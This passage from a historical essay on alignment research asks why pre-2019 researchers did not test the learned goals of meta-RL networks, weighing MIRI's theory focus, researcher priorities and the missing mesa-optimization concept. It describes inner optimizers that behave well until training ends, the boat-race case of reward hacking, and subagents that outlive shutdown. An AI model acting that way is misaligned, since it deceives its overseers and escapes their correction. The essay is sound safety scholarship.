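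The work therefore contains a network that learns in its activations, and it also examines what goes on in trained agents, but these are different networks. The observer learned to predict behavior, not to earn rewards, and the experiments used it to understand other agents. So the paper also belongs among the tools, although it comes closer to the missing experiment than the work on inverse reinforcement learning does. An alignment researcher who trained such an observer on meta-RL agents to find out what they pursued would have met the definition.

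### How rare such work was

The May 2018 literature review by Everitt and colleagues is a good place to look for counterexamples. It lists about 210 references, and none is a study of recurrent meta-RL or a discussion of optimization daemons. It also compares the problems in nine research agendas, some of which the reviewers inferred from recent publications. Most of the agendas include some version of how to specify the right goal, but only two, DeepMind's and the one from OpenAI and its co-authors, list distributional shift. None lists the problem that training might give a system a goal nobody specified.

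The review separately lists less obvious problems that had received less attention. One is that an AI system might create other agents to help it, and that these might keep running after someone shuts down the original. Another comes from Paul Christiano's argument that some very general hypotheses about the world contain simulated agents, which might try to influence anyone who relies on those hypotheses. As with optimization daemons, a process that nobody meant to be an agent ends up containing one. But the argument concerns an idealized method of prediction, and Everitt and colleagues say it is unclear how far the problem would affect any practical system.

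They also describe two attempts to understand what deep RL agents had learned. DeepMind used Psychlab, a 3D environment, to give agents tests from psychology, which led to a simple improvement in one of the agents. Other researchers analyzed the activations of a network that played Atari games to see how it represented its policy. So by 2018 people were studying both the behavior and the activations of trained agents, and safety researchers knew about it.

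This is strong evidence that the goals of meta-RL networks were not an established topic in alignment. It is weaker evidence that nobody had tried an experiment, so it is safer to call such experiments rare than absent. The review leaves out *Machine Theory of Mind*, which came out three months earlier, so it could have missed other borderline work. It also could not cover the last seven months of 2018, and surveys like this rarely pick up weekend projects or failed experiments.

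Lists of machine learning research show a similar pattern. The "meta-learning" directory kept by the writer Gwern has 14 entries dated 2016, 24 dated 2017 and 33 dated 2018. Judging by their titles, none of these 71 works is about what goals a trained network acquires. The first entry whose title mentions risks from learned optimization is the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The directory is one person's selection, and a work may include a relevant experiment that its title doesn't mention. But the directory shows that alignment researchers had plenty of meta-learning research to draw on.

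A more thorough check could search, entry by entry, the bibliography in Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. It covers research that is both motivated by the safety of transformative AI (TAI) and informative about it. The requirement about motive fits the definition of an alignment researcher used here, but it would exclude a revealing experiment by someone with no interest in safety. Finding nothing would therefore be good evidence about published alignment research but weak evidence about machine learning as a whole.

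### Four tests for an explanation

The gap might not need a special explanation at all. Only about 25 months passed between the first recurrent meta-RL papers and the end of 2018. Suppose, purely for illustration, that alignment researchers published 30 experimental papers in that time, and that each had a 5% chance of being about the goals of a meta-RL network. The probability that none of them was is:

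$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

With 100 papers, the probability would be only about 0.6%. So in a small enough field, many reasonable topics will go unstudied for two years by chance. There is more to explain if the field was large, or if this topic should have seemed much more attractive than others.

One way to test an explanation is to check whether its supposed cause was present from late 2016 to the end of 2018, and whether the neglect eased when the cause weakened. Papers by Krueger and colleagues, Ortega and colleagues, and Rabinowitz came closer to the missing experiment in spring 2019. An explanation based on something that changed only with Hubinger and colleagues' paper in June 2019 would have to account for these earlier papers.

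Another test is to compare groups. If the cause was peculiar to MIRI, for example, OpenAI and DeepMind should have produced the missing experiments. If they did not, something else must have held them back. The comparison is better for ruling out causes than for measuring how much each one mattered, because every group produced almost no experiments of this kind. The groups were also not independent. The paper on human preferences had authors from both OpenAI and DeepMind, and Leike and colleagues developed their absent-supervisor environment with Max Harms and others at MIRI.

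Comparing the same person at different times avoids some of these problems. Pedro Ortega co-authored the gridworlds paper in 2017 and was the lead author of DeepMind's 2019 review of networks that learn through memory. Rabinowitz worked on *Machine Theory of Mind* and later wrote a paper on how meta-learners learn. A lack of suitable people is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation at DeepMind, though both researchers may have been busy with other work in between.

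A third test is whether experiments followed soon after the missing concept appeared, allowing some months to run them and write them up. They should have if the lack of that concept was the obstacle. If they did not, either the explanation is wrong or there was a second obstacle. Even a prompt increase could have other causes, because new researchers and better tools can arrive in the same few years as a new concept.

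The most direct way to test an explanation is to check it against what researchers said at the time. The best evidence would be a 2017 note in which an alignment researcher considers an experiment on a meta-RL network and gives a reason for not doing it. Recollections from after 2019 are less reliable, because by then people had the term "mesa-optimizer" and could easily read it back into their earlier thinking.

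Leike and colleagues do give reasons for some related choices. For example, they say they left interpretability out of their suite because it was harder to turn into a gridworld, not because they considered it unimportant. But neither they nor Everitt and colleagues explain why their work leaves out the goals of meta-RL networks, and people seldom write down why they did not run an experiment. Any explanation of the gap therefore has to infer researchers' reasons largely from what they published and what they chose to work on instead.

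## Explanation one: the theoretical focus of MIRI-style research

One explanation of the gap is that alignment researchers took their methods from MIRI, which did mathematics and ran few experiments. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. Much of the alignment field worked in MIRI's manner between 2016 and 2018.
2. People who worked in that manner had reasons not to experiment on existing AI systems.
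3. Without those reasons, someone in the field would have studied what meta-RL networks pursue.

MIRI's writings contain reasons against running experiments, though these apply to some experiments much more than others. But MIRI received only a small share of the field's funding, and laboratories with quite different approaches also rarely experimented on meta-RL.

### Why MIRI put theory first

MIRI's first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argued that nobody should trust a smarter-than-human system just because it had behaved well in tests. Its designers would also need to know exactly what problem it was meant to solve and why that system should solve it. Nobody can work out why a system should succeed before someone has built it, but researchers could already try to state the problem precisely,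 so the agenda proposed starting there.

Soares and Fallenstein's main illustration of the limits of testing was a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit with a regularly repeating signal. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would have left out radio waves, so the algorithm would never have found this solution there. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find far stranger solutions, with much worse consequences.

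Soares and Fallenstein took their model of progress from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but they argued that it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without understanding the ideal one. They wanted similar foundations for intelligent agents in general. Their topics included several that don't require a trained network, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved, and how it could trust an agent smarter than itself.

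In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares explained that MIRI chose its problems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, they could not write a program to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. Nobody knows how to make a program find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, especially if the model later replaces atoms with protons and electrons. With the same computer they could, roughly speaking, solve any reinforcement learning problem by considering every possible hypothesis about where the reward comes from. Soares saw deep learning as a way to make it practical to solve problems of this kind, which were already understood, and he gave such work a lower priority for alignment.

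By this standard, a meta-RL network looks like an unpromising subject for research. It approximates the best strategy for a bandit, and with two arms a computer can already find that strategy exactly. With unlimited computing power, nobody would need to train the network at all. But the network might acquire the wrong goal because training is a shortcut. Researchers who assume unlimited computing power to find the deeper problems also assume away this one, at least in the form it takes in trained networks.

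Soares's other criteria give reasons both for and against experiments on meta-RL. MIRI wanted problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address and that people could not safely hand over to a machine. The goals of meta-RL networks fit the first criterion well, since almost nobody was working on them. But MIRI also wanted tractable problems, and by "tractable" Soares meant open to productive mathematical research, which counts against a bandit experiment.

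MIRI's focus on theory did not depend on expecting machine learning to fail. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant suggested that the quickest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms. The participant added that someone who started from safety would build something very different. A person with this view could take machine learning seriously and still see little point in closely studying the systems it produced.

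### Inner optimizers without experiments

MIRI's researchers did think about systems that acquire goals by accident. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) surveyed the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The part about conflicts inside such an agent, *Subsystem Alignment*, appeared on 6 November 2018. Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised the whole text in August 2020, so its current wording, which uses terms from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, may differ from what readers saw in 2018.

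Like Hubinger and colleagues, Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search for solutions may find one that is itself an optimizer with a different aim. If the outer search selects for making pizza, the inner optimizer may aim to knead dough. A capable enough inner optimizer might even realize that it was being selected and behave well until training ended.

They then argue that testing alone cannot rule this out. Imagine a program that should only ever print 1. A single 0 would be a disaster, and nobody can understand the code. Let $W_p$ be the time at which program p first prints 0, with $W_p = \infty$ if it never does. Among programs of length L, the longest finite wait is:

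$$B(L) = \max_{p:\ |p| = L,\ W_p < \infty} W_p$$

An observer who knows only the program's length, L, has to watch for B(L) steps to be certain that it will never print a 0. B(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The average wait across all programs of that length does too, even if all but one are easy cases. This is because the average is at least B(L) divided by the number of programs, which grows only exponentially with L.

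Ordinary testing has a milder version of this problem. Wang and colleagues tested their network on 300 new bandits. A network that went badly wrong on one bandit in 10,000 would have about a 97% chance of passing such a test without a failure.

Both calculations are about proving that a system is safe. They are much weaker as arguments against an experiment that looks for a failure, because one clear case shows that a failure can happen. In the bandit experiment with the flashing light, a network that settled on the flashing arm would have shown that a learned procedure can follow something other than reward, while one that settled on the rewarded arm would have shown much less. MIRI's reasons therefore explain why its researchers did not expect to prove a system safe by experiment, but not why they published no experiment to find out whether the problem they were describing occurred.

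What they wanted to learn probably explains the rest. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science and more applied alignment research to engineering. They start from what confuses them about agency and usually do not try to connect a research problem to a particular way an AI system might fail. Someone with these interests might read the 2016 meta-RL papers and find nothing that resolved the confusion. *Embedded Agency* cites neither paper, even in its revised version.

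### MIRI's turn toward machine learning

MIRI also worked on topics other than agent foundations in these years, which complicates the explanation. In May 2016 it announced a second research program, on machine learning. It planned for three people, half of its team, to spend most of their time on the program for at least a year. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described the program. MIRI released the paper that July, four months before the first papers on recurrent meta-RL with deep networks.

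The paper covers eight topics. Three are about human oversight: how a system can detect when its training examples leave a new case ambiguous, how it can imitate a person, and how it can act in ways that an overseer can assess. Another is about giving a system goals about the world, not just about its sensor readings. Three more deal with restraint, such as avoiding large side effects or stopping once a goal has been achieved well enough. The last is about removing the incentives to deceive operators or acquire resources, which almost any goal creates.

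Two of the examples come close to the missing experiment. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to judge brightness instead. The bandit with the flashing light has the same structure, with the reward in place of the tank and the flash in place of the weather. But Taylor and colleagues were thinking of classifiers, and wanted one that would notice the ambiguity and ask a person about it.

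They also suggested building Atari-style games with glitches that a clever player could exploit, and testing whether agents could score well without using them. So MIRI's agenda allowed for experiments on ordinary learning agents. But these games would test how an agent handles a flawed objective that people gave it, and none of the eight topics covers whether training might leave a system with an objective nobody chose.

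MIRI made little progress on this program. In MIRI's August 2016 strategy update, Soares expected modest results from five researchers. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI published Soares's scores for progress in each area, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI counted most of the machine learning program under error tolerance and value specification.

| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
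|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logical uncertainty and agents' models of the world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter agents | 1 | 4 | 1 |

MIRI had both practical and philosophical reasons to prefer the older, more mathematical topics, since work on them had gone better. The predictions for 2017 were also low because they covered only public results, and MIRI was moving effort into research that it did not plan to publish. It wanted to avoid speeding up the arrival of advanced AI, and to spare its researchers from weighing the risks of every result.

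MIRI's review of 2017 described these new private projects as relying much more on hands-on programming, and MIRI was hiring software engineers that year to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. Meanwhile, three of its researchers were studying how Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, might give rise to misaligned subagents. MIRI was therefore working on unintended optimizers during the same years as the meta-RL experiments, but in a system that no computer can run exactly.

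*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) outlines MIRI's private research. MIRI was writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test its intuitions. It was also looking for a new basis for optimization that would be more transparent than gradient descent. Soares explained why by comparing gradient descent to evolution, since it too might produce a system whose internal aims differ from those it was trained for.

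So by November 2018 MIRI had programmers, an interest in experiments and an explicit worry about learned goals. It responded by looking for a replacement for gradient descent rather than examining what gradient descent produces. Soares justified this by arguing that even after major progress on making current systems robust, an advanced system built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. MIRI's reasons were therefore mainly against experimenting on networks like those of Wang and Duan, not against experiments in general.

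Since MIRI kept the details private, outsiders cannot rule out that someone there experimented on meta-RL. One theme on Soares's list was experimenting with deeper alignment problems than people had previously put into computational environments, which could include meta-RL, but his preference for alternatives to gradient descent makes such an experiment unlikely. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI reported limited progress on the directions it had begun in 2017, and in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares judged that they had "largely failed".

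### How much of the field worked this way

Grants give a rough measure of how widespread MIRI's style of research was. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo compared grants from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, in an August 2026 post, the first in a series about the field's past decade. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. MIRI's share of these grants was a little under 9%.

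The comparison with OpenAI exaggerates how small MIRI was within alignment research, because OpenAI was a general AI laboratory and the grant also gave Open Philanthropy a seat on its board. Without OpenAI, MIRI's share rises to about 27%. Its share also depends on the year. Ngo puts the 2016 grant to MIRI at $500,000 and says Stuart Russell received ten times as much for CHAI, which fits Open Philanthropy's figure for CHAI's founding grant. Grants can also last for more than a year. MIRI planned to spend about $2.25 million in 2017, so $3.75 million would have covered its costs for 20 months.

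Counting people gives the premise more support. In its August 2016 plans, MIRI named eleven researchers across its two agendas, and Yudkowsky and Soares were to spend part of their time on research. The field was so small that this was probably a sizable fraction of the people working mainly on alignment. But five of the eleven were on the machine learning agenda, so they can't be counted as avoiding machine learning.

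Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo, who quotes him, thinks this was a poor reason for giving MIRI so little money, because most AI researchers did not yet take the risks seriously. Dewey's remark is still useful evidence about the field, because he was trying to find out how widely people accepted the approach and concluded that few did outside MIRI's circle.

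MIRI's approach was therefore one of several. It may have been the most common among people who had worked on alignment since before 2015, but by 2017 most of the new money was going to other approaches.

### Laboratories that did run experiments

The strongest objection to this explanation is that OpenAI and DeepMind did not run the missing meta-RL safety experiment either. Their safety researchers trained deep RL agents in 2017, to learn from human preferences and to test for safety problems in gridworlds, so MIRI's case against studying such systems evidently did not stop them. Each laboratory also employed people who had written one of the 2016 meta-RL papers. If MIRI's methods had been the main obstacle, one would expect these laboratories to have run the experiment.

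A defender of the explanation can answer that MIRI influenced which questions other groups thought important, even if it did not influence their methods. MIRI had ways to do this, since in 2017 it aimed its outreach mainly at leading AI groups, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, and was working on a research project with DeepMind. Some of its terms had also entered wider use.

But the two groups also exchanged ideas. Taylor and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, who was then becoming involved with OpenAI, for seeding many of the ideas in MIRI's machine learning agenda. The groups were open about their differences, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links to an explanation of why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research. MIRI also paid attention to experiments. *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute republished, pointed readers to the work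 on human preferences and to a DeepMind study that used cognitive psychology to interpret neural networks.

The appeal to MIRI's influence has a deeper problem, because the worry about unintended optimizers was largely MIRI's own. If MIRI had set the agenda at OpenAI and DeepMind, researchers there would have heard more about this worry and had more reason to study networks that themselves learn.

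A better reply combines two causes. People at MIRI worried about learned goals but saw little value in experiments on trained networks. People at OpenAI and DeepMind ran such experiments but did not, as far as their publications show, have learned goals in mind. MIRI's theoretical focus then explains why the people with the clearest motive did not run experiments on learned goals, but not why the people with the clearest opportunity also did not. This fits the record better than the original argument, but it gives up the claim that removing MIRI's outlook would have been enough for the experiments to happen.

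The timing also fits the combined version better. MIRI took up programming in 2017 but published no meta-RL experiments afterward. Some of the spring 2019 papers that came closer to the missing experiment came from DeepMind, which had never adopted MIRI's methods.

MIRI's conceptual work may even have made the first experiments happen sooner. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and four others wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which linked recurrent meta-RL to mesa-optimization. Without MIRI, more alignment researchers might have been training networks in 2017, but they might also have taken longer to see why recurrent meta-RL networks mattered.

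### Ngo's defense of conceptual work

Ngo thinks alignment research went wrong by giving up on theory, so he would reject the suggestion that too much theory held the field back. He argues that science advances mainly through new concepts, which eventually combine to replace an older way of describing the subject. One of his examples is the idea that a trained policy can have goals separate from its training objective. He considers this insight so important that people now find it hard to appreciate how new it was. He acknowledges that readers might discount his opinion because he now works on agent foundations, but adds that he was fairly dismissive of the subject for his first five years in AI safety.

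Several readers disagreed in the comments. One doubted that intelligence is simple enough to have theories like those of physics, and expected any tractable theory to rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. Such pessimism has been wrong before, but it could still be right about intelligence, and Ngo grants that some fields have stayed messy. Another reader, who had contributed a central result to agent foundations, loved the subject as mathematics but saw little connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now developing.

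Opinion inside MIRI is more favorable. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a clear success for its time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Influencing discussion is a weaker achievement than producing the theory MIRI hoped for, but it matters for the history of meta-RL because researchers first needed a reason to study the subject.

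In the objection most relevant to meta-RL, one commenter pointed out that working steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's engine had depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, but conceded that Black was closer to an experimenter than to a modern theorist. Ngo's account of science has room for someone like Black, because he accepts that new concepts can come from experiments as well as from mathematics or philosophy. Training a bandit network to find out what it pursues would have been an experiment of that sort. The network would have been useless as a product, but a way to make the idea of a learned goal more precise.

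## Explanation two: few researchers were trained in experiments, and they had other priorities

OpenAI and DeepMind had people who trained deep RL agents to study safety, but they did not run the missing experiment. There may have been too few of them, or they may have preferred to work on other problems. If the main obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, a larger field would probably have produced the experiment, since anyone with the skills and an interest in safety should have been fairly likely to try it. But if the main obstacle was priorities, even the best-placed people would have worked on something else, and hiring more of them would mostly have added work on the problems they already favored.

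Researchers' other priorities explain more of the lack of experiments than the shortage of trained researchers does. The field was small and deep RL was hard to learn, but a bandit experiment needed only one competent person, and the field had more than one.

### How many people worked on technical safety

The headcounts for these years are reconstructions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists about 70 organizations that had worked on technical AI safety, with the year each began and its number of full-time researchers. McAleese made an intuitive guess at each number after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. For earlier years, McAleese assumed that every organization had always been its present size. On that assumption, the table adds up to 108 people in 2016.

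That is too high, as McAleese accepts. The method counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010, and 15 people in David Krueger's Cambridge group from 2016, when Krueger was still a graduate student in Montreal. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model.

In an earlier estimate, from 2022, McAleese had assumed that each organization started with one person and grew in a straight line. If it began in year f and had N people in the final year e, its size in year y is:

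$$n(y) = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{y-f}{e-f}$$

Applying this formula to the 2025 table gives much lower totals:

| Year | Constant size | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 |
| 2018 | 134 | 53 |

The straight-line method undercounts staff at organizations that grew early and then stopped. It gives MIRI seven people in 2016, but MIRI's own plans listed eleven researchers. The true totals are probably between the two columns, closer to the lower one.

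Neither column separates people who could train a neural network from people who proved theorems, but the author lists of experimental papers give a rough idea of how many experimenters there were. The human-preferences paper, the gridworlds paper and the two Berkeley papers on inferring rewards have 18 different authors between them, about 40% of the lower total for 2017 and 16% of the higher one. These percentages are very rough, because some of the 18 were machine learning researchers outside the organizations McAleese counted, some may not have trained any networks themselves, and other experimenters published elsewhere. Still, the author lists suggest that the field had a dozen or two people with the necessary skills.

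The best evidence of a shortage comes from DeepMind. Richard Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls in the second post of his series, *What just happened?* (2026), that the technical safety team struggled to recruit because it took artificial general intelligence (AGI) far more seriously than the rest of the company did. The team mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds.

Researchers without experimental training could still learn to run experiments. Jan Leike's 2016 doctorate was on the theory of idealized reinforcement learning agents. Leike co-authored the human-preferences paper in June 2017 and was lead author on the gridworlds paper that November.

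### How hard deep RL was to learn

Matthew Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, described reproducing that same human-preferences paper as an outsider. Rahtz's pessimistic estimate for this side project was three months, but it took eight. Rahtz spent about $850 renting computers and also had free use of a university cluster.

Debugging the system until it worked on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version of the code. Training kept failing for a couple of months because of a mistake in how the program scaled rewards and pixel values, which didn't show up in the reward predictor's accuracy. Rahtz advised newcomers to expect to get stuck for several weeks at a time.

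Even correct code did not always work. In one task the agent only had to move a dot to the center of a square. When Rahtz ran three new copies of a job that had succeeded before, only one of them learned the task. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

This makes a failed run hard to interpret. Suppose a programmer thinks the code is equally likely to be right or fatally flawed, that correct code succeeds in one run out of three, and that flawed code never does. After n failed runs, the probability that the code is right is:

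$$P(\text{right} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{(2/3)^n}{1 + (2/3)^n}$$

One failure lowers it only from 50% to 40%, and three lower it to 23%. Getting it below 5% takes eight failures. Rahtz's agents needed about ten hours to learn the Atari game Pong, at about $5 a run, so eight failed runs would cost about $40 and would take more than three days if done one after another.

Specialists had the same trouble. Papers of the time reported widely different scores for the same standard algorithms, because the results depended on the settings, the code and the random seed. Rahtz quotes a warning that even five seeds might not be enough to show that one method was better than another.

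But Rahtz had chosen a difficult paper. It involved two networks that learned at the same time, one of them from video clips, and several processes running in parallel. Rahtz advised choosing papers with few components, and the basic bandit experiment has very few. Its network receives a few numbers at each step, and the programmer can compare its score with those of known strategies, so a mistake is easier to notice. Others had already reproduced the experiment and released their code.

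The difficulty of deep RL helps explain why a philosopher or a mathematician did not run the experiment over a weekend, but not why nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind ran it. Their safety researchers had already built the harder system that took Rahtz eight months to reproduce. The experiment would also have cost little by the field's standards.

Rahtz thought the project had done a lot for engineering skills but little for research skills, and concluded that the harder part of research is finding ideas that are interesting, tractable and concrete. Many more people could have trained a bandit network than would have thought to ask what goal it was pursuing.

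### Whether chance could explain the gap

As the earlier calculation showed, a small field can miss a reasonable topic by luck. If alignment researchers published 30 experimental papers in these two years, and each had a 2% chance of being about recurrent meta-RL, one would expect 0.6 papers on the subject, and there would be none at all about 55% of the time. Both numbers are illustrative guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. This is the chance of no papers for some other values:

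| Chance that a paper is on recurrent meta-RL | 20 papers | 30 papers | 60 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 30% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 0.2% |

Someone could replace the figure of 30 with an actual count from Riedel and Deibel's database, which was meant to cover all safety research from 2016 to 2020. The count may well be lower than 30, since a later analysis of the field's output found fewer than 20 new alignment preprints and forum posts in 2017, including theory. Replacing the 2% would require counting how many comparable deep RL papers were about recurrent networks that learn.

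The lack of experiments is less surprising for two more reasons. First, a paper on recurrent meta-RL would have filled the gap only if it tested what goal the network pursued, so the chance that a given paper would fill it is lower than the share of papers on the subject. Second, the papers were not independent choices, because the same few people wrote several of them. Three of the six people who wrote the human-preferences paper also worked on the gridworlds.

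A more serious limit of the calculation is that the 2% figure assumes safety researchers chose their topics as other researchers did, although they had an apparent reason to be more interested in meta-RL than most. If that reason had made them five times as likely to choose it, the probability would be 10%, and the chance that none of 30 papers covered it would be only 4%. An empty record is therefore about 13 times as likely if they saw no special reason to study meta-RL as if they saw one and acted on it. Chance can explain the gap fairly easily only if alignment researchers did not find these networks especially interesting, and whether they did is still in question.

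### John Schulman and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

John Schulman had the background in both AI safety and meta-RL that the missing experiment required. In June 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda whose lead author was Dario Amodei. That November he was the second author of *RL²*, one of the two papers that introduced recurrent meta-RL with deep networks, in which a trained network learns through its activations.

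According to Ngo, Schulman was sympathetic to safety but worked mainly on reinforcement learning, including developing PPO, which became a standard training algorithm. By 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as partly an alignment project and arguing that models that can look things up will be more honest.

Schulman had the skills, the equipment and contact with safety research, so a lack of these cannot explain why he did not run the experiment. A defender of the shortage claim could answer that he was not mainly an alignment researcher, and that the field lacked people who had these skills and also put alignment first. This answer has some merit, but Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with him, did put alignment first and was running deep RL experiments at OpenAI by 2017. Schulman's case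 also leaves open whether the idea of testing a meta-RL network's goals ever came up.

*Concrete Problems* itself gives a good idea of what its authors thought was worth studying. It uses the example of a cleaning robot to set out five problems:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess closes its eyes.
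- **Scalable oversight:** the robot has to learn which stray objects to throw away, though people can check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) appears in AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022), but it says that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. It focused on problems that machine learning researchers could work on with the systems they had.

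"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight deals with an objective that is right but takes too many resources to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift can arise even when the objective is right and the system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect. The paper attributes these two problems to poor training data or a model that is too limited.

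An agent that seeks red things when its training rewarded reaching doors does not fit this scheme. The reward was correct, and the agent may know which objects are doors, but it has learned a different goal. The paper leaves out that possibility, so a researcher who followed its list in 2016 could have worked on safety for years without any reason to look for learned goals. Distributional shift was the closest problem on the list, but people studied it as a question of competence, as in the lava gridworld.

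### Why human feedback came first

Researchers who could run deep RL experiments put much of their effort into getting objectives right, and they had evidence that wrong objectives were a real problem. In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that went around in circles, hitting the same few targets for points, instead of finishing the race. The failure was easy to see in the video. Nobody had a comparable example of a network that received the right reward but learned the wrong goal.

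Human feedback was also part of longer-term plans. Ngo describes three proposals from around 2018 for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. In Christiano's iterated amplification, many systems, each imitating a person, work together on tasks too hard for one person. In Geoffrey Irving's debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. In Leike's recursive reward modeling, trained assistants help people evaluate other systems. All three need a way to train systems on human judgments, so it made sense to develop that first.

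These plans occupied much of the field's experimental talent. AI Watch, a directory of people and organizations in AI safety, associates Christiano, Amodei and Buck Shlegeris with iterated amplification, and six people, including Leike, Krueger and Tom Everitt, with recursive reward modeling. The field had perhaps a dozen or two experimenters, so there can't have been many left for unrelated projects. AI Watch lists Chris Olah, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Olah had the right skills to examine a meta-RL network, but in those years he studied networks that classify images.

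The small workforce and strong priorities reinforced each other. A field with enough people for ten projects will do the ten that look best, and an eleventh has to wait even if everyone agrees it is good. But this affects large projects much more than small ones. Training a 48-unit network on bandit problems would have taken one person away from work on human feedback for a few weeks, so a researcher who thought it might reveal a new kind of failure would have had little reason to put it off.

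Researchers also had an argument for solving the specification problem first. If people cannot express what they want, a network that faithfully pursues its training objective will still do the wrong thing. The argument is sound, but solving the specification problem would still leave inner alignment unsolved. Researchers could have used a bandit experiment to test for inner alignment failures without solving the specification problem, because the correct reward in a bandit task is obvious.

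### Whether incentives set the priorities

Ngo argues, less charitably, that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic drifted toward work that made AI systems more capable and found reasons to call it alignment. He thinks a farsighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have written much the same series of papers applying human feedback to language models. He attributes the drift partly to the appeal of money, prestige and being close to power, which he says were a large part of why he joined OpenAI himself.

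This would help explain why researchers neglected meta-RL safety experiments. A bandit network that prefers flashing lights is no use in a product, and it probably would not have impressed machine learning researchers, who could have replied that the designer had simply trained it on a misleading signal.

Ngo's view that progress depends on new concepts also underlies *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026). He warns there that working within the concepts of mainstream machine learning may seem the safest and most reputable choice without being so. He now thinks Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, made a significant mistake by pushing so hard for alignment researchers to engage with those concepts. He also thinks alignment researchers put off people in machine learning by treating informal, abstract arguments about risk as much more decisive than they were.

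Ngo's account fits the years after 2019 better than the years before. In 2017 researchers were applying human feedback to simulated robots and Atari games, and the products that later made it valuable did not exist. Ngo was not at either laboratory in 2016 or 2017, so he cannot say from experience why people there chose their projects. Recurrent meta-RL was also fashionable in capabilities research, so a safety researcher who wanted to impress colleagues might well have been drawn to it. Incentives may explain why that researcher would have studied how well the networks learned rather than what goals they learned.

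The spring 2019 papers that came closer to the missing experiment are better evidence that priorities mattered more than the number of researchers. McAleese finds that the number of safety researchers grew only slowly until about 2020, although a method based on founding dates would miss a burst of hiring inside an existing organization. Ortega, Rabinowitz and Krueger were all active before 2019, so those papers did not depend entirely on new recruits.

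## Explanation three: the concept of mesa-optimization was missing

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in June 2019, and within three months alignment researchers were publishing plans for experiments on learned goals. This order of events suggests that earlier researchers did not run the missing experiment because they lacked the concept. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody would think of testing what a meta-RL network pursues without the concept of mesa-optimization.
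2. Alignment researchers did not have that concept before 2019.
3. Once they had it, they ran such tests.

Whether this explanation is right depends on what "the concept" means. Researchers had a rough form of the idea that optimizing one system can produce another with its own aims in 2003, and a name for it by about 2016. The published record before 2019 seems to lack both a definition that tells experimenters what to measure and the observation that recurrent meta-RL networks might be examples. The 2019 paper made that observation, but its definition still left experimenters unsure what to look for.

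### The idea and its first name

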